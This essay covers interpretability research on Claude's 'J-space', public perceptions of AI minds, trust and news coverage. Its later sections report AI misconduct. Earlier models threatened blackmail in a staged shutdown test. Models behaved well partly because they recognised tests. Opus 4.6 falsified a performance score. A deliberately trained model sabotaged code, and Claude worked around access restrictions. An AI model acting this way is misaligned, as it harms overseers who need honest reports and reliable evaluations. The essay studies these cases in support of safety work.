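A model doesn't need the J-space for everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked what language a passage was in, the model's answer was French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

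They then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell to near zero. The model's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. It could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could keep its intermediate results in the text.

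Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as deleting the J-space entirely. That slightly overstates the removal, because the researchers removed ten lens directions and around 25 are typically active at once. The damage was smaller with narrower bands.

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, but this share doesn't measure how much the J-space affects the model's output. Similarly, account numbers in a bank's records might vary enormously between applicants without affecting any loan decision, while the number of missed payments varies little but decides many of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that a direction picked out by the lens can explain almost any share of the variation.

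Their analysis also suggests caution, because the lens relies on an average, which can hide effects that vary between prompts. If an activation raises the score for a word at a rate of 3 in half of all prompts and lowers it at the same rate in the other half, the average is zero and the lens misses it, even though it affects the score every time. The lens is therefore better at detecting patterns that last over many tokens and have the same effect in different contexts. Some of the J-space's most workspace-like qualities may come from the way the researchers looked for it. Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory only on toy models, and they take no position on whether the J-space is a workspace. The lens's bias can't explain the results of the swaps, because those changed the model's answers.

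### Is it like human conscious thought?

According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised systems that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and use it for a new purpose. Walking and parsing grammar mostly don't need the workspace, but planning a recipe does.

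Much of this has a counterpart in the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 can report what is in it. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport and swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the J-space, it answered "Rugby". It can also bring concepts into the J-space on request. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange". A concept appeared more often when they told the model to ignore it than when they never mentioned it, which also happens to people who try not to think of a white bear. The model's later layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, which fits the idea of a broadcast.

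Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory's modern form, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. Their commentary is not entirely independent, because Anthropic invited it, the two discussed the work with its researchers while it was still changing, and Dehaene used a Claude model to help with the first draft. But the discussions led to harder tests. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly. Neural activity for a faint image either dies away or rapidly strengthens and spreads, and Dehaene and Naccache had objected that nobody had shown anything similar in the J-space.

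Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model a blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___":

input = (1 − *α*) × (first country) + *α* × (second country)

In the early layers, the activations shifted smoothly as *α* rose from 0 to 1. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to those for one country and then switched abruptly to those for the other.

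A second objection was that the J-space seemed to hold too much, with about 25 active directions compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. But many of those directions are near-synonyms or parts of a single idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any layer.

In another test, from research on self-control, researchers gave the model a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. They asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it failed to avoid the name about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the part of the human brain that holds back an automatic response.

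The brain can sustain a thought by circulating signals through the same circuits. A language model's activations pass through its layers once for each token, so it can think for longer only by writing something down and reading it again. But it can look back at anything earlier in the text, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations, and probably no sense of continuing as the same self.

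Human thoughts also include images, sounds and planned movements, but the J-space consists almost entirely of words. That may be because the model can only produce words, or because the lens can't detect anything else. The lens has one direction for each token, so an idea that needs several tokens, such as "prompt injection", shows up as separate words. It also ranks words without showing how they fit together, so a reader can't tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens shows mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could report or contain something the lens can't read.

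These models seem to resemble people most in doing familiar things automatically and using a small shared store for less familiar ones. This resemblance is easy to overstate, because even a pocket calculator stores intermediate results. As Nanda points out, any network that solves a problem in several steps has to keep such results somewhere, and it is efficient to keep them in a form that many parts of the network can use. It is more surprising that the model uses the same store to reason and to report on its thinking. But its false account of carrying the one suggests that the J-space doesn't give it full knowledge of itself.

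### Concepts of emotion

Language models also represent emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2026, describes these representations in Claude. Dehaene and Naccache cite it as evidence that emotional intensity in Claude varies continuously. This is compatible with their workspace theory, in which a thought is either in the workspace or not, but can be stronger or weaker once there.

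To predict the next word of a novel, a language model needs some representation of what the characters feel. A pattern for desperation could represent the feelings of a character, the user or the assistant the model is playing, so it doesn't show that the model itself feels desperate.

In one J-space experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness. "Thinking" was among the lens's top ten words in 58% of the places they checked, and "feeling" in 17%. When they suppressed the J-space in some of the model's layers, Claude still wrote fluently about itself, but in a detached and mechanical way. The same thing happened when they asked it to describe a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The account stayed detailed but read like a log of events. So the J-space seems to help the model write about anyone's experience, and the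 change in Claude's self-descriptions doesn't necessarily mean that its usual ones report something real inside it. Anthropic says that its experiments don't show whether Claude can feel anything.

### How much can anyone explain?

Researchers can't give a single percentage for how much of a language model they understand. A natural language autoencoder might recover 70% of the variation in a layer, but it reads only that layer, and some of the text it produces is false. The J-space covers less than 10% of the variation but seems to carry most of the hidden steps in answering the questions that Gurnee and colleagues tried.

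Gabriel Goh's test would settle the matter, but none of these methods comes close to passing it. The test is whether a readable version of the network can replace the original without any loss of accuracy. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens is worse than the older lenses at predicting the next token. It wasn't designed to do that, but its poorer predictions mean that it leaves out much of what determines the model's output. It shows some of what a model is working with, but little about how the model computes it.

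Researchers can make more modest checks. They can predict what will happen if a concept changes, as in the spider experiment, and count how often they are right. They can confirm a result with a second method that works differently. Other teams can repeat the experiment on other models, as Nanda's did, and researchers can plant something in a model and see whether a colleague's tools find it. These checks are better at confirming that something is present than at ruling out anything else.

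The lens, for example, can miss a count that the model is keeping. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages with lines of roughly equal width and asked it to continue them. Claude broke its lines in about the right places, so it must have kept track of their length. But in one typical passage the lens showed no numbers, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

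## Is an AI that seems to have a mind more frightening or less?

A machine that thinks like a person might be easier for researchers to interpret and still disturb everyone else. Most people will never look at its activations, but they will notice whether it seems to have a mind. Experiments suggest that their reaction depends on what kind of mind they see. Many people are uneasy about machines that seem able to feel, but mostly not about machines that seem intelligent. Human touches such as a name or a voice can even increase trust.

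### Thinking and feeling

Psychologists use "mind perception" to mean how much people see a thing as able to think or feel. They call the ability to think, including planning and self-control, "agency", and the ability to feel, including pain, hunger and fear, "experience". People see both in adult humans but mostly only agency in machines. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT's abilities from 1 to 100. The average rating was 59 for abilities such as memory and planning, and 12 for feelings such as happiness and guilt.

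Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, linked unease about human-like robots to the belief that they can feel. They showed 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar, either from the front, with its human-like face visible, or from behind, with only its wiring visible. Participants rated how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 to 5. The average was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. People who saw the face also thought the robot was more able to feel, but not more able to plan, and people who thought it more able to feel were more unnerved.

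Both averages are near the bottom of the scale. Gray and Wegner found much larger effects when they described a mind in writing. In one experiment, 45 people read about a supercomputer that was merely powerful, could also plan and control itself, or could also feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In another, 44 people read about a man who was normal, couldn't plan, or couldn't feel. The table shows how unnerving each one was:

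| Description | Normal | Planning changed | Feeling changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer (ability added) | 1.22 | 1.36 | 3.27 |
| Man (ability removed) | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.88 |

Gray and Wegner think people are disturbed when something breaks their expectations about what can have feelings. Ten years before ChatGPT came out, they suggested that a chatbot that conveyed emotions might be unnerving too.

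The supercomputer result is striking, but each version had only about 15 readers, mostly around 19 years old. The description also mentioned hunger and fear, so readers may have worried about what a hungry or frightened computer might do as much as about its having feelings at all. A computer that felt only contentment would have been a useful comparison.

### The uncanny valley of mind

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, but that liking drops sharply when the resemblance is close but imperfect. He called this drop the uncanny valley. *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (Stein and Ohler, 2017) proposed a similar valley for minds. According to the technology news site Digital Trends, 92 people put on virtual reality headsets and watched a scene of characters making small talk. The researchers varied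 only whether they told people that humans or computers controlled the characters, and whether they said the conversation was scripted. People found the scene eeriest when they believed the characters were autonomous AI. Everyone saw the same characters, so their appearance can't explain the difference.

*The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, by Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, reports online experiments in which people found a robot that could feel eerier than one that could plan, and a robot that could plan eerier than one with no mind. Gray and Wegner had found no clear effect of planning, but they had so few participants that they could easily have missed a small one.

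The effect also appears in larger samples. In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) had 391 German speakers and 617 Americans read about a robot called Ellix, which either just followed its programming or could think and feel. On a seven-point scale of eeriness, the German speakers gave Ellix an average of 1.91 without a mind and 3.38 with one, and the Americans gave it 2.40 and 3.78. Both ratings for the version with a mind were below the midpoint of 4, so the average reader was uneasy but not terrified. The experiments don't show whether thinking or feeling mattered more, because that version of Ellix could do both.

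People who enjoy exploring technical systems were less affected. Among German speakers one standard deviation above average in this enjoyment, a mind raised Ellix's eeriness by 0.97 points, compared with 2.00 points for those one standard deviation below. The American figures were 1.00 and 1.67. Even the enthusiasts found Ellix eerier with a mind. The questionnaire measured interest rather than knowledge, so these results don't show that understanding technology calms people.

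*The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, by Wang, Cheong and colleagues, contrasts two explanations for the original uncanny valley. One is that people are disturbed when they see a mind in a robot. The other is that a robot's human face leads people to expect a mind, and they become uneasy when it seems to be missing. If the second explanation is right, a machine with a convincing mind might be less disturbing than a clumsy imitation. It fits Gray and Wegner's man who couldn't feel, but not their supercomputer, which nobody had mistaken for a human.

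### Are people protecting human uniqueness?

Stein and Ohler link the unease to a threat to human distinctiveness. People may like to think that only humans have empathy, for example, and resent a machine that seems to have it.

Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *I, Robot*, tested a version of this idea by showing 55 students photographs of 12 robots. Some were plainly machines, some were humanoid (with a head, arms and legs but no skin or hair), and some were androids that were hard to tell from people. The students rated how human each robot looked, how far it blurred the line between humans and machines, and how much damage it could do to people and human identity. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

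| Type of robot | Looks human | Blurs the line | Could do damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.02 |
| Humanoid | 2.51 | 2.87 | 2.56 |
| Android | 5.57 | 5.76 | 4.12 |

In the researchers' mediation analysis, ratings of how much a robot blurs what it means to be human accounted for nearly all the difference between androids and mechanical robots in perceived damage to human identity. But the two ratings overlap, because thinking that a robot blurs what it means to be human is close to thinking that it could damage human identity.

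In a second study, 60 students also rated how far the robots could think and feel. Müller and colleagues conclude that appearance explains the blurred line in a way that perceived mind does not, but this may be too strong. Perceived feeling accounted for an estimated 1.22 of the 3.77-point difference between androids and mechanical robots, and the range of plausible values (−0.01 to 2.26) only just included zero. Photographs also show almost nothing about a robot's mind, so the study favored appearance as an explanation.

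Grundke and colleagues expected a robot with a mind to especially disturb people with strong monotheistic beliefs, because such beliefs often give humans a special place in creation. More religious German speakers found both versions of Ellix eerier, but religion didn't significantly widen the gap between the two versions in either country. This counts a little against the uniqueness explanation, though people can value human uniqueness without being religious.

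Chatbots have no face or body to make them seem human, but they can write poems and console people. *The Embodied Hijack*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that exposure to language models changes which attributes people consider uniquely human, and argues from this that such reactions can last beyond a single conversation. If people decide that something else makes humans special, the threat may fade as they get used to chatbots, but it may also return each time a machine learns to do that too.

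### When human-like traits increase trust

Other research suggests that people accept machines more readily when they have human-like traits. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had human cues such as a name, gender and voice, even though these had nothing to do with how well the cars drove. People are also slower to lose trust in a human-like system after it makes a mistake. Tully and colleagues found that people who see AI as magical are more willing to use it, so its human-like abilities can attract people as well as unsettle them.

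Colombatto's own experiment separated trust in a machine's intelligence from trust in its feelings. The 410 participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw an earlier participant's choice, which they believed was ChatGPT's, and could change their own. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent followed its advice more often. For someone who saw no feeling in it, rating its intelligence 10 points higher was associated with changing their answer about 3 percentage points more often when it disagreed.

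People who saw more feeling in ChatGPT were slightly less likely to follow its advice, perhaps because they expect an emotional machine to be erratic or biased. Those who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow its advice more. These are only correlations. The advice was also about population questions, and someone who wants advice about a divorce might prefer a machine that seems to feel.

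The largest experiments with a real chatbot found no general effect on trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as human-like and 75% as conscious. The second figure probably reflects the question more than what people believe. When the researchers asked people, in their own words, what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More people mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%) and how fast it replied (23%). When Colombatto and colleagues asked Americans to rate ChatGPT's consciousness from 1 to 100, half answered 6 or less.

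Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then gave 2,400 people in six countries different versions of the chatbot. The most human-like version had a human name, varied its speed, used informal language and emojis, and was warm. The least human-like version was neutral and factual. Participants played a game in which they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. They entrusted practically the same amount to these two versions, although they wrote more messages to the human-like one.

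The averages may hide differences between countries. Human-like design increased self-reported trust in Brazil, while one version reduced it in Japan. These results are tentative because only about 100 people used each version in each country. But 76% of participants in the first study said they would like an AI even more human-like than the one they had just used, which suggests that human-likeness is not generally frightening.

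Researchers have found unease and trust in different kinds of experiment. In the first, they tell people that a machine can feel, or show them a robot that looks almost human, and ask how creepy it is. In the second, people use or judge a helpful system with a few human touches. Schimmelpfennig's human-like chatbot didn't seem significantly more conscious than the plain one, so it may not have triggered the unease that Gray and Wegner's supercomputer did. The same person could have both reactions, such as trusting a car with a pleasant voice but being horrified to learn that it feels afraid on the motorway.

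Designers have limited control over which reaction they get. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight chatbot designs and found that a human-like writing style did the most to make a chatbot seem human, but design accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed to people. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression did more than knowledge to make a chatbot seem conscious, although the same cue could have opposite effects on different people. A model that shows users its doubts in writing might therefore seem more conscious, even if its makers only wanted to show how it reached an answer.

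### Does it matter how people write about AI?

Journalists and companies often write that a model "thinks" or "decides". Critics worry that this makes people misjudge what AI can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes people's views of AI.

The researchers recruited 900 English-speaking US residents online and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The researchers edited each text into two versions. The first used human verbs and presented the AI as acting by itself, while the second used plainer verbs and presented it as a tool. For example, the first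 said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the second that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

A fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited warnings about AI, including an article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and an account of a test in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

To measure the effect of the wording, the researchers compared how much each group's answers had changed:

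effect of wording = (average change with human-like wording) − (average change with plain wording)

On loss of control, averaged over the two technologies, this gives −0.52 − (−0.55) = 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The table shows the same calculation for the other main questions, alongside the change in the group that read the warnings:

| Question | Effect of human-like wording | Change after warnings |
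|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.03 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing works | −0.03 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | +0.03 | −0.14 |
| AI will replace human work (scale from 0 to 1) | +0.01 | 0.00 |

The wording hardly mattered. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be with and without an effect. For these four questions, the results were 7 to 9 times more probable if the wording had no effect than if it had one. However, the calculation treats half a point on a five-point scale as a small but meaningful effect, so it can't rule out a much smaller one. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

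A single text could also do little to undo years of reading that AI "thinks". Readers of the plain version had presumably seen the human-like wording many times before and would keep seeing it afterwards.

The warnings had a much larger effect. Readers' opinion of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their faith in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The researchers found an inconclusive change in views on loss of control, but that comparison is misleading because people judged mild statements before reading, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and stronger ones afterwards, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, as one would expect with stronger statements.

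Comparing the groups with one another is more useful. All five started with an average between 3.17 and 3.23. After reading, the average was 3.07 for the warnings, 2.88 and 2.81 for the two texts on language models, and 2.44 and 2.49 for the two on recommendation systems. So the warnings probably left people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been.

Both versions of the language-model text said that nobody fully understands these models, so comparing them can't show what effect that statement had. People who read about language models ended up about 0.4 points more worried about control than those who read about recommendation systems. The statement may be part of the reason, but the texts differed in many other ways. Also, one of the three statements people judged afterwards was that AI may act in ways "not fully understood by anyone", and those who read about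 language models could have agreed with it simply because they had just read something similar.

The statement didn't obviously put people off AI either. Readers of both language-model texts became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, by 0.13 points. The rest of the text may have impressed them enough to outweigh any alarm. To find out, researchers would have to give a similar group the same text without the statement.

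### Would a machine that thinks like us be less feared?

Many people think AI that can feel would be more dangerous than AI that can't. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view. Among the public, 59% agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. The public mostly doubted that such AI existed yet, putting the chance at 5% in the median response, but 41% thought developers should never choose to build it.

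A company that announced a machine with a human-like mind would therefore probably alarm more people than it reassured. It might do better to say that the machine reasons like a person but feels nothing, since Gray and Wegner's planning supercomputer hardly unnerved anyone. But people may not believe that a machine can reason like a person without feeling, especially if it does very human work. Most of the public in Dreksler's survey thought AI would need subjective experience to match human therapists, judges or authors of complex books, while most of the researchers did not.

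People also can't see whether a machine thinks like them. A model could have human-like structure inside, such as the shared store of concepts researchers found in Claude, and still sound mechanical. Another could chat warmly while working in a way unlike human thought. People might prefer talking to the second model, even though the first might be easier for researchers to interpret. If a bank gave its loan network a friendly name and voice, some applicants might trust it more, although this wouldn't help anyone understand why it had refused them.

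## Would progress in interpretability make the public less anxious?

Interpretability research can help researchers understand and repair AI systems without most people noticing. It could affect how the public feels about AI in four main ways. People could come to understand AI themselves, AI could become safer as researchers find its faults, people could trust inspectors who understand it, or they could read about the findings in the news.

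### Could people come to understand AI themselves?

Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Reading the names of those 30 million features at one per second, eight hours a day, would take almost three years. Reading a billion would take about 95 years, and the reader would still not know how the features work together.

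Nearly everyone would therefore have to rely on a summary. A short explanation can make people feel they understand more, as the skin cancer experiments showed. But an honest summary would also have to say how much is still unknown, and that could worry people more.

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger recounts Olah's view that people who build AI currently think it normal not to know how their models work inside. If they came to understand them partly, the rest might become "glaring and concerning". Olah compares this to building bridges. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done this for another.

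Olah had AI researchers in mind and counted their discomfort as a benefit, presumably because they could respond by designing models more carefully. Most other people can't do that. A driver who learns that nobody has checked a bridge can only worry or take another road. The shock would probably be greatest for people who had assumed engineers already understood AI.

### Could AI become safer because researchers find its faults?

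Amodei thinks public concern is justified because developers can't rule out that training has taught a model to deceive people or seek power. He calls their ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Developers can question a model and watch what it does, but Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it isn't reliable.

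Opacity also makes it hard to convince sceptics of the risks. Nobody had caught a model "red-handed" in real use, so the arguments about deception were only theoretical, and some people found them compelling while others found them laughable. Amodei wants better evidence partly because it would help rally support for dealing with the risks. So even on this hopeful view of interpretability, some findings are supposed to worry people.

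In July 2026, Anthropic published several findings of that kind, which its researchers made with the Jacobian lens. In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as a company's email assistant. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down. Some earlier Claude models had threatened blackmail in this situation, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. However, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything, which suggests that it had recognised the test. When the researchers switched off the patterns for these and similar words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

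Anthropic calls this concerning but concludes only that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. This caution seems right, because switching off the patterns could have disrupted the model in other ways, and a model that can't represent fiction isn't quite the same as one that believes a situation is real. "Some of the time" could also mean anything from rarely to often.

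The company also used the lens in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that contained the score and left the system unchanged. The lens showed "realistic" over the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false numbers. Anyone who checked the file could have found the edit, so the lens mainly added evidence that the model represented what it was doing as deceptive.

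The lens was more useful on a model that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately trained in a way that led it to sabotage code. At the start of the model's responses to ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud", even when the code looked unremarkable. It showed no such words for an unmodified model.

Researchers can use planted faults like this one to measure how well their tools work, because they know what there is to find. Hubinger describes an early version that Olah's team used. One researcher alters an image network so that, for example, it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another has to find the change with interpretability tools alone, without looking at the network's mistakes. Amodei reports that several teams passed a similar test on a language model, some with the help of interpretability tools. A team that finds 14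 out of 20 planted faults might also find about 70% of natural ones, but only if those are as easy to find.

AI becomes safer only if someone can also repair the faults. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes a training method that Anthropic developed from this work. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles when interrupted mid-task, but didn't train it on the tasks themselves. Its rate of fabricated answers fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and its rate of attempted deception from 0.38 to 0.05. The old behaviour largely returned when the researchers suppressed the relevant ethical concepts in the J-space, so the training seems to have worked through those concepts. These are test results too, though, and a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

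Developers still find many faults by watching what a model does. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

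In a 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he was willing to bet it would work like a true medical scan within five to ten years. He feared that this might be too late, because extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

With 2027 less than a month away, it is hard to tell how close Anthropic is to its target, because its updates don't give the share of problems that its interpretability tools detect. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a narrower aim, with a deadline of 1 October 2026, to learn things from interpretability that tests of behaviour alone would miss. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in this part and warned that the work might not be finished by the time a new model came out. Its October update says that interpretability evidence now features in all recent system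 cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. But Anthropic had done less testing of its safety arguments with deliberately misaligned models than it intended. It has retired the goal, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) currently sets no dated goal for making models behave as intended.

Even if it does, people would feel safer only if somebody told them that researchers had found and repaired faults, and they believed it.

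### Could people trust inspectors instead?

Aircraft passengers rely on engineers' understanding, but people sometimes take medicines that nobody fully understands. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Until then, people trusted it because it worked and they had long experience of its side effects.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that trust in AI should work like this too. Shen begins by asking what someone trusts a system to do, which could be diagnosing a disease, treating people fairly or keeping data private. How far the system deserves that trust is then a probability:

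trustworthiness = probability that the system does what someone trusts it to do, given the evidence about its behaviour

Someone who can run the system on any task and any data can collect this evidence without looking inside it, so Shen concludes that interpretability isn't necessary for trust. It often isn't sufficient either, because a complicated program may fail in ways that nobody foresaw from reading it. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned readers about some code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

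Many examples support Shen's view. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who at first check their pulse by hand gradually learn to trust their pacemakers. But Shen accepts that looking inside can help. If researchers discover that an image network recognises chocolate sauce by detecting spoons, they can predict, without testing thousands of pictures, that it will fail on pictures of sauce without a spoon.

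The Wilson Center's *Developing Trust in Black Box AI* similarly argues that the public can trust an algorithm it doesn't understand if people develop and monitor it responsibly. But it also reports that when IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended different cancer treatments from the ones doctors had chosen, without explaining why, the doctors refused to believe that its recommendations were better. Poor training may have contributed to the program's failure, so this case doesn't show that doctors would reject a system with an excellent record.

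A bigger difficulty for Shen's argument is that an AI system, unlike a pill, may recognise that it is being tested. Shen treats AI as a tool that always gives the same output for the same input. Claude could meet this condition and still behave differently in a staged test than in a real company, because the emails it reads would be different. Shen would presumably answer that tests should be more realistic, but this becomes harder as models get better at distinguishing tests from real situations.

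Claude's developers have evidence that this already matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found during the audit of Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, their tool detected this belief in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, but in most of them the model hardly ever mentioned it.

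In a more recent post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to review audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the reviewers judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

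A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model would make a threat in a share *p* of real situations, and its developers test it *n* times. If it behaves the same way in tests, then:

chance of seeing no threats = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model would make threats in 0.3% of situations, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 tests is about 5%. So developers who see none can be fairly confident that the model would make threats in fewer than 0.3% of real situations. But if the model recognised 900 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 would be informative, and they would rule out only rates above about 3%.

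Shen's argument works well for systems that can't tell a test from real use, or don't act on the difference. Researchers may have to look inside a language model to find out whether it is such a system. It would be enough to detect reliably whether the model had recognised a test and whether that had changed its behaviour, without understanding the whole model.

The public would also have to trust the inspectors. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, points out that most information about AI's risks still comes from the companies that make it. It also reports that Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, study internal data and interview employees. METR was assessing how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating and did not look inside its models. It concluded that the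 company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could publish.

It is encouraging that an inspector was able to contradict the company in public. But readers can't check METR's more detailed estimates, and Anthropic invited METR in and decided what to redact. Aircraft manufacturers don't have this much control over their inspectors. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support independent evaluators inside AI companies, including who would pay them and what they would be allowed to see.

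### What happened when the findings became news?

Most people who hear about interpretability will probably hear about it from journalists. They could report the July 2026 research in several ways: that researchers could read more of a model's thinking, that this thinking resembled human thought, or that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

The test drew the most alarming coverage. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* quotes one Indian AI specialist, Ansh Mehra, who found the research "scary", and another who found it "worrying for real-world deployment". A third called it an important step for transparency and safety. Mehra also said that language models were becoming more mysterious by the day. His reaction fits Olah's analogy, though it seems odd given that the tool lets researchers see further into the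 models. Mehra had once taken a chatbot's reply to be its first thought, and now knew that much more lay behind it.

The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности*, a Russian report, also led with the blackmail test. According to its headline, Claude behaved ethically in safety checks because it recognised that it was under surveillance. The first sentence has "partly because", which is closer to what Anthropic claimed, but the many people who read only headlines will miss it.

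Other outlets were more interested in consciousness. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* notes that the research paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, and mentions the model trained to sabotage code but not the blackmail. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs*, an Economist article, uses the research to introduce the scientific debate about whether machines could be conscious. Tahir's (2026) neutral summary has a slightly sinister headline, *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*. In *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, on IBM's website, Bergmann (2026) writes that reactions were polarised and that people often took Anthropic to be claiming its models were conscious. Since many people think AI that can feel would be more dangerous, this misunderstanding could cause alarm even without the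 blackmail.

Some coverage was reassuring. Business Standard's *Inside Claude* presents the research as a way to make AI safer and more transparent, and says it doesn't show that Claude is conscious. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, emphasises opportunities for better training and oversight. But the same ability can sound less comforting in a headline, as in Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'*.

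The falsified score received much less attention than the blackmail over an affair, perhaps because blackmail makes a better story. The Insider mentions the score, but NDTV, Axios and The Decoder don't. This is a pity, because the score came from an audit of a model that Anthropic was about to release and didn't depend on switching off anything inside the model.

These reports are a small selection, and they show what people could read, not how they felt afterwards. The experiment by Hou and colleagues provides some evidence of how readers react. People who read several warnings, including one about an earlier version of the blackmail test, lost some of their faith in safety testing.

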